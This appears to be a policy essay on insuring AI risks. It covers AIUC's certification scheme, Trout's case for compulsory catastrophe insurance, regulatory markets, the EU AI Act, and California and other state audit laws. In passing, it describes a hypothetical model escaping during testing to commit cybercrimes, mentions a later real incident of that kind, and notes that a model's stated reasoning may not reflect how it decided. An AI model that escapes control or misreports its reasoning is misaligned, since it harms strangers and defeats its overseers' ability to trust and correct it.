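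The report's explanation is that the American economy depends heavily on AI: the leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so a loss of confidence could set off a crash. That is plausible, but it weakens the scenario as an argument for insurance. The report concedes that no insurer could fully protect itself from such a shock. Insurance could at most prevent the damage caused by the sudden loss of cover, and the report doesn't estimate how large that damage would be.

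The figure of $100 billion in direct damage is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. According to the report, COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, so an AI-assisted pandemic could do far more than $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion is twice the level at which, by the report's estimate, private cover would disappear almost entirely.

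Above about $50 billion, it proposes several other sources of money. One is a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, which Dattani has also proposed. Another is catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full sum upfront, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage. Most of the money for the worst disasters would have to come from governments.

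### Trout's framework

Trout's December 2025 paper makes the most careful argument for insuring catastrophic AI risks. He works for AIUC and thanks Dattani for comments. He says that AIUC did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. AIUC still stands to gain if governments act on the paper, because compulsory insurance would increase demand for its tests.

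Trout starts by imagining a perfectly rational company that has to pay for all the harm it does. It would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. Real companies often stop earlier. Insurance adds moral hazard, so it makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. That can happen only where companies were already too careless, for reasons that affect their insurers less.

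He then sorts accidents by size and by who gets hurt. The examples are his:

| | Harm to the product's buyers | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, and costing over $100 million | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a customer's main platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

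Trout expects insurance to improve safety most in the bottom right-hand corner. Customers already press developers to prevent the customers' own losses, but a stranger whose computers an escaped model attacks can't pressure the developer by taking their business elsewhere. An accident of this kind, the Hugging Face attack, happened seven months after the paper, though none has yet been catastrophic.

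Developers also have reasons to neglect rare disasters. They are racing for market share, and a safeguard against something that may never happen wins few customers. Safety research costs money upfront, and rivals can copy the results. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and managers may leave before a rare disaster happens. Trout's evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

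Even a well-meaning developer could cause a disaster that damages the whole industry's reputation. Suppose ten companies each consider releasing a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Trout argues that developers need a way to share information and restrain one another before that happens.

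### Whether bankruptcy is the main problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court orders. Such a company has less reason to be careful, which is the standard argument for compulsory insurance. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can work. He had expected this to be the main argument for compulsory AI insurance as well, and had said so in earlier work.

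Trout changed his mind after comparing developers' finances with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could all pay it, but many start-ups couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was then valued at $300 billion but losing billions of dollars a year. Its valuation has since risen, reaching $852 billion in March 2026 according to Reuters. He also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and concludes that the race between developers matters more.

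The conclusion is sound for a loss of $20 billion. But Trout chose that amount because insurers could cover it, and the disasters that worry him most could cost far more. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic. Companies would avoid paying for most of the damage from the largest catastrophes, and insurance with a $20 billion limit would hardly change that.

### A mandate and a mutual

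Trout doubts that developers will choose to buy insurance against catastrophic losses, so he wants the law to require it. The mandate would apply only to a few major developers and would exclude routine losses such as those from bad advice. Developers could not meet it through a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and that insures only that company. A captive would be no more independent than the developer, and its money would come from the developer.

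Trout would like the mandate to produce a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. Developers then couldn't shop around for the least demanding insurer, as buyers of cyber insurance did, and the insurer would benefit whenever its research prevented an accident. It would also have no stake in which developer won the race, so it could hold them all to the same minimum. Trout promises only a minimum standard of safety, since he sees no reason why an insurer would push developers to the ideal level.

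Kvist expects voluntary cover for agents to grow until it reaches the laboratories, while Trout thinks the market won't get that far without a law. Trout also expects the least from the kind of insurance that AIUC sells now, which mainly covers ordinary failures that hurt a product's buyers. He says such insurance can still help a careful developer prove its quality, but he sees much less reason for the government to intervene there. As an AIUC employee, he had little to gain from saying so, which makes the paper easier to trust.

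Trout's argument relies mostly on economic theory, which is its weakness. He doesn't estimate how much a mandate would improve safety, and some of the evidence he reviews is mixed. For example, studies disagree about whether companies facing less competition spend more on controlling pollution.

The plant owners in the nuclear mutual sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by helping one another. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and the members of an AI mutual might use its rules to keep out newcomers or protect the largest firm. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, and according to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

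INPO could also turn to a regulator when persuasion failed. Trout recounts that it once forced out the two top executives of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can take away an operator's licence. A mutual of AI developers could threaten to cancel a reckless member's policy, but the threat would matter only if the law stopped that member from operating without insurance.

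## What the scheme needs from law and government

Kvist thinks markets should lead on AI safety and the law should follow. He argues that legislatures are slow and that bills in different American states conflict. Insurers and auditors can start now, and lawmakers can later codify the practices that work. He told the Cosmos Institute that regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law", and that AI progress will make governments less able to handle the hard questions it raises.

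He and his co-authors also want clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, compulsory insurance for some companies, a single standard, and government backstops, which are state promises to pay for losses above what private insurers cover. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the riskiest AI deployments "really should be insured" and noted that the law often requires insurance for cars and houses, but he didn't call outright for a mandate.

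The two positions are consistent on technical rules. A legislature doesn't need to decide how an agent should check its answers, and AIUC can revise a standard every quarter, which no parliament could do. The positions conflict over liability. An insurer rewards a safeguard only to the extent that its client would have to pay for the harm, as in the example of the firm liable for a quarter of the harm. The law therefore has to make clients liable for harm to strangers before insurers will reward safeguards against it. Trout says that sceptics and supporters agree that insurance won't govern AI well without help from public policy.

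Contracts can fill part of the gap, but suppliers often write them. CSIS cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to 12 months of the customer's fees. A business that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most $60,000.

Trout would go further for certain catastrophes and make developers liable without proof of negligence. Insurers would then have less reason to spend money arguing over blame and more reason to study the technology. But developers would also pay for disasters they couldn't reasonably have prevented, which could make cover very expensive. If insurers refused to sell it, Trout says, the government could more or less force them to offer it through a joint pool, though that would be far from a market-led scheme.

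### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", which Kvist recommends, give the state a larger role than his own scheme does. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government chooses the outcome and licenses several private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each company in the industry must hire one.

For example, a government might decide that banks' AI agents may disclose a customer's records to the wrong person no more than once in ten million conversations. One private regulator might require filters and monthly test attacks on the agent. Another might keep agents away from most records. A bank could choose either regulator. If the second regulator's clients exceeded the limit, the government would withdraw that regulator's licence. Officials would have to count leaks but wouldn't need to know how to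 build a filter.

Kvist's summary of the idea mentions private competition, government oversight and liability rules. It leaves out the licence and the duty to take part, and AIUC-1 has neither:

| | Regulatory market | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | The government | AIUC, after consulting clients, buyers and researchers |
| Who can stop a lax regulator | The government, by withdrawing its licence | Buyers and insurers, by no longer relying on it |
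| Must companies take part? | Yes | Only if a customer insists |
| What competitors have in common | The outcome they must achieve | Nothing, unless they choose to |

The licence is meant to stop competition from lowering standards, as it did when cyber insurers with short application forms took business from stricter rivals. A company in a regulatory market may still prefer a lenient regulator, but that regulator will lose its licence if its clients keep missing the target. This works for frequent failures such as leaks, but much less well for a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, because a careless regulator's record would probably look perfect for decades.

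The design also suggests how Kvist could want both competition and a single standard. The government could set one outcome for everyone and let private bodies compete over methods. If the single standard is instead a private one that everyone uses, such as AIUC-1, little competition would remain.

### Hayek and the price of risk

Kvist's other argument for markets comes from Hayek, whose best-known example is the price of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Kvist thinks insurance premiums can signal risk in the same way. A start-up that has never heard of prompt injection can still see that its premium rises by half when it lets its agent make payments.

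Hayek's argument depends on a price that people actually pay. Most cover for AI agents is silent, meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, so it has no separate price. Exclusions have no price either, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In Hayek's example, buyers of tin also pay for all the tin they use, whereas an AI company's premium leaves out harm that the company doesn't have to pay for. A standard isn't a price either. A small group of people at AIUC collects expert advice and decides what everyone else should do, which is closer to the planning Hayek criticised, although rivals are free to write a better standard.

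CSIS also raises the political objection that insurers are not democratically accountable and nobody requires them to weigh the public interest beyond their own losses. CSIS answers that the alternative was often no rules at all. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s, and the main laws it produced covered narrow areas. This supports Kvist's claim that legislation is slow, though cyber insurers did little in that time.

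### What has happened to the EU AI Act

Kvist told the Cosmos Institute that superhuman AI might arrive before the EU AI Act takes effect. Taken literally, this was wrong when he said it, because the first bans applied from February 2025, five months before AIUC's launch. The dates given by CSIS are:

| Part of the Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited uses of AI | February 2025 |
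| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The law that postponed the Act's rules for these systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. Kvist can fairly cite the delay in his favour, because the postponed rules on testing, records and human oversight are the part of the Act most like AIUC-1. His prediction could still come true for those rules.

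But private standard-setting was also slow. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and private associations write most of those. The parts of the Act already in force carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a company that ignores AIUC-1 loses at most a certificate and the customers who wanted it.

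The EU did worse on liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025. A revised law on defective products now covers software and AI, but Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks it keeps the limits that made the old one largely ineffective. Withdrawing the directive may set back efforts to govern AI through insurance more than postponing the rules did.

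### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on private AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a state seal of approval for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove one, for example over a conflict of interest.

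The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation to develop or use AI in California, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and the law the first of its kind in the nation. The second claim seems doubtful, because Connecticut's governor had signed a similar law in June.

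In November 2025 Dattani told Labenz that SB 813, in an earlier version, failed to make the companies creating a risk responsible for it, and he warned against safe harbours with "too many free passes". The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show what he meant. If a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

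Legislators later removed that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victim can argue that the auditor tested the wrong thing. Dattani's complaint about free passes therefore no longer applies, and CSIS's description of SB 813 as a safe harbour is out of date. The law still doesn't meet Dattani's other wish, that companies take responsibility for the risks they create, because it creates no new liability.

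The companion law is stricter, but only towards auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public register. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must state what they could not check, keep their evidence for ten years and let employees report misconduct. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead.

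An ordinary AIUC-1 assessment probably falls outside this definition, since companies usually seek one to satisfy a customer. If AIUC wanted to sell covered audits, two rules in AB 1405 would make that difficult. One forbids auditors to assess controls they helped design or install, and Dattani said AIUC gave its smallest client hands-on help installing safeguards. The other bars any auditor whose financial interests could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

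That second rule conflicts with Kvist's main answer to the comparison with Moody's, which is that a tester should have money at stake. SB 813 takes the same position as AB 1405 and forbids designated organisations to accept payment that depends on the result of an assessment. If AIUC receives a share of insurers' profits, its income depends partly on whether its clients pass and buy cover. Kvist would say that the same arrangement makes AIUC careful. California's agency will have to decide how to treat a tester with both incentives, which could determine whether a company structured like AIUC can qualify.

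The timetable is very close to the order Kvist recommends, with private standards coming before government criteria. By January 2028, AIUC-1 will be two and a half years old and, if AIUC keeps to its schedule, will have been revised about ten times. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing private standards when it writes its criteria, and to let companies reuse earlier audits where possible.

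### Other states and Washington

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. Its law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS points out that neither Illinois nor New York, which also requires audits, licenses auditors or sets standards for their independence, so developers could end up choosing agreeable reviewers and treating audits as a formality. The federal government has instead chosen a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, so it has the weakness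 that Kvist and Dattani see in voluntary commitments generally.

A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would combine compulsory audits with licensed auditors. The main approaches compare as follows:

| Law or draft | Must developers have audits? | Does the government approve the auditors? | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | Yes | Courts may consider an audit |
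| Connecticut's pilot, from July 2027 | No | Yes, up to five | Courts give an audit a defined weight |
| Illinois and New York | Yes, for the most advanced models | No | The legal duty itself |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

Of the laws already passed, Connecticut's comes closest to Hadfield's idea, because the state sets the outcomes and licensed auditors work out the technical criteria. The federal draft would add a requirement that large developers hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months.

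These state laws differ, as Kvist says, but they don't contradict one another, so a developer could obey all of them with some duplicated work. Auditors may have more trouble, because they could need separate approval in each state. Recognising other states' auditors would help, and Connecticut has asked its state university to study whether to do so.

### What AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board for

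AIUC had a chance to ask for rules that would bring it business when the Financial Stability Board consulted on how banks and other financial institutions should adopt AI. The Board's recommendations don't bind anyone, but national regulators often draw on them. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, submitted on 22 July 2026, lists Dattani among its contributors but not Kvist. It proposes three fairly modest amendments:

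- Independent staff who challenge an important AI project should examine its test results, and the evidence that its safeguards work, as well as the paperwork.
- For high-risk uses, people who neither built the system nor run it should review those tests. They can be the bank's own employees or outsiders.
- A bank should check its own set-up of a system as well as the supplier's certificates.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and says this is why it doesn't recommend any particular certificate. The amendments would still help AIUC, because a bank without AI specialists would probably hire an outside tester. But AIUC would have asked for more if it were trying to write itself into the rules.

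The response also makes a good argument against a single private standard. AIUC warns that relying on a few testers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If 1,000 banks use agents that passed the same 5,000 scenarios, they could all share a weakness that those scenarios miss. Insurers covering those banks would then face the simultaneous losses they fear most.

Two smaller proposals would help insurers. AIUC wants institutions to classify incidents and near misses the same way so that they can compare cases. It also wants investigators to rely on records of what an agent did, such as the tools it used and the permissions it had, rather than on the model's stated reasoning. That reasoning may not reflect how the model reached a decision. The records could help determine whether the model or the client's settings caused a loss when a policy covers only one of these causes.

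### The Center's four recommendations

CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks more of government. It recommends that:

1. the US standards agency, NIST, build a database of AI incidents
2. state insurance commissioners and federal officials agree on how broad AI exclusions should be
3. Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses, with industry money paying first, as under the Price-Anderson Act
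4. governments license independent auditors and speed up work on the standards they use

The case for the database is the strongest, because the other proposals depend on its data and people who agree on little else support it. Underwriting the Agent Economy, which Kvist co-wrote, recommends a voluntary one. CSIS would copy the American system for aviation near misses, in which pilots who report their own mistakes get limited protection from punishment. CSIS would also make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, since companies facing a lawsuit are unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

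CSIS cites an exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley that removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the claimant's lawyer mentions AI. The working group would advise against wording that broad. It would also set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks from 2019. The deadline would lead to some new exclusions, but companies would at least learn about these gaps before they had a claim.

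CSIS would wait for loss data before starting the backstop. The delay is sensible, because Kvist expects insurers to be cautious, and an insurer that expects the state to absorb its losses has less reason to inspect its clients. China is more willing to take that risk. In March 2026 four government bodies there issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves, which may well speed up adoption.

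The fourth recommendation calls for the most caution. The non-profit Fathom devised the idea of independent verification organisations and paid for the CSIS paper, as the paper discloses. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a January version of the bill, also names Fathom as the bill's source. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but its support is less independent than it looks.

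CSIS treats an Ohio bill as the best model for such a law. Under the bill, courts would presume that a developer isn't liable for harm within the category of risk an auditor has verified, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. This is a stronger version of the protection Dattani objected to in California. It would give developers a good reason to pass an audit but little financial reason to do more than the auditor asked. It would also reduce their need for liability insurance.

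Gabriel Weil has objected that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit ratings. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and Congress gave it power to supervise them in 2006, just before the financial crisis. Licensing verifiers would protect the public only if the regulator were willing and able to revoke their licences.

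Some insurance scholars doubt that the market needs this much help. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that its proposals would help that market develop sooner. This is a reasonable answer, since cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

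### Whether certificates could delay binding rules

Kvist assumes that good private practices will eventually become law. But those practices could make legislation less likely, because politicians and voters may decide that the problem is already being dealt with. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, they found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

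AI certification may work differently, and AIUC-1 is far from covering a whole industry. But the finding is a problem for Kvist's case, because certification would weaken demand for regulation most if it succeeded. The White House accord may be the more immediate danger, since most of the leading American developers have signed it and it requires very little of them.

The draft Great American AI Act shows another way this could happen. It would introduce licensed auditors and, in return, override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. CSIS, which otherwise likes the draft, says the override should give supporters pause, and thinks the duties that Illinois and New York have imposed on developers are close to the limit of what it would cover. If Congress kept the override but weakened the audits, private verification would have helped remove binding rules without putting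 much in their place.

SB 813 is a milder case. McNerney's office announced that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks", although the law doesn't require any developer to have its risks assessed. Legislators could easily treat the subject as finished. But they also passed AB 1405, and a register of competent auditors would make compulsory audits easier to introduce later.

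Whether voluntary schemes lead to law or replace it probably depends on whether someone is required to reconsider them later. Connecticut's pilot includes an evaluation that must recommend whether to make the programme permanent. California's agency will report to the legislature on its working groups, but SB 813 sets no date for deciding whether audits should stay voluntary.
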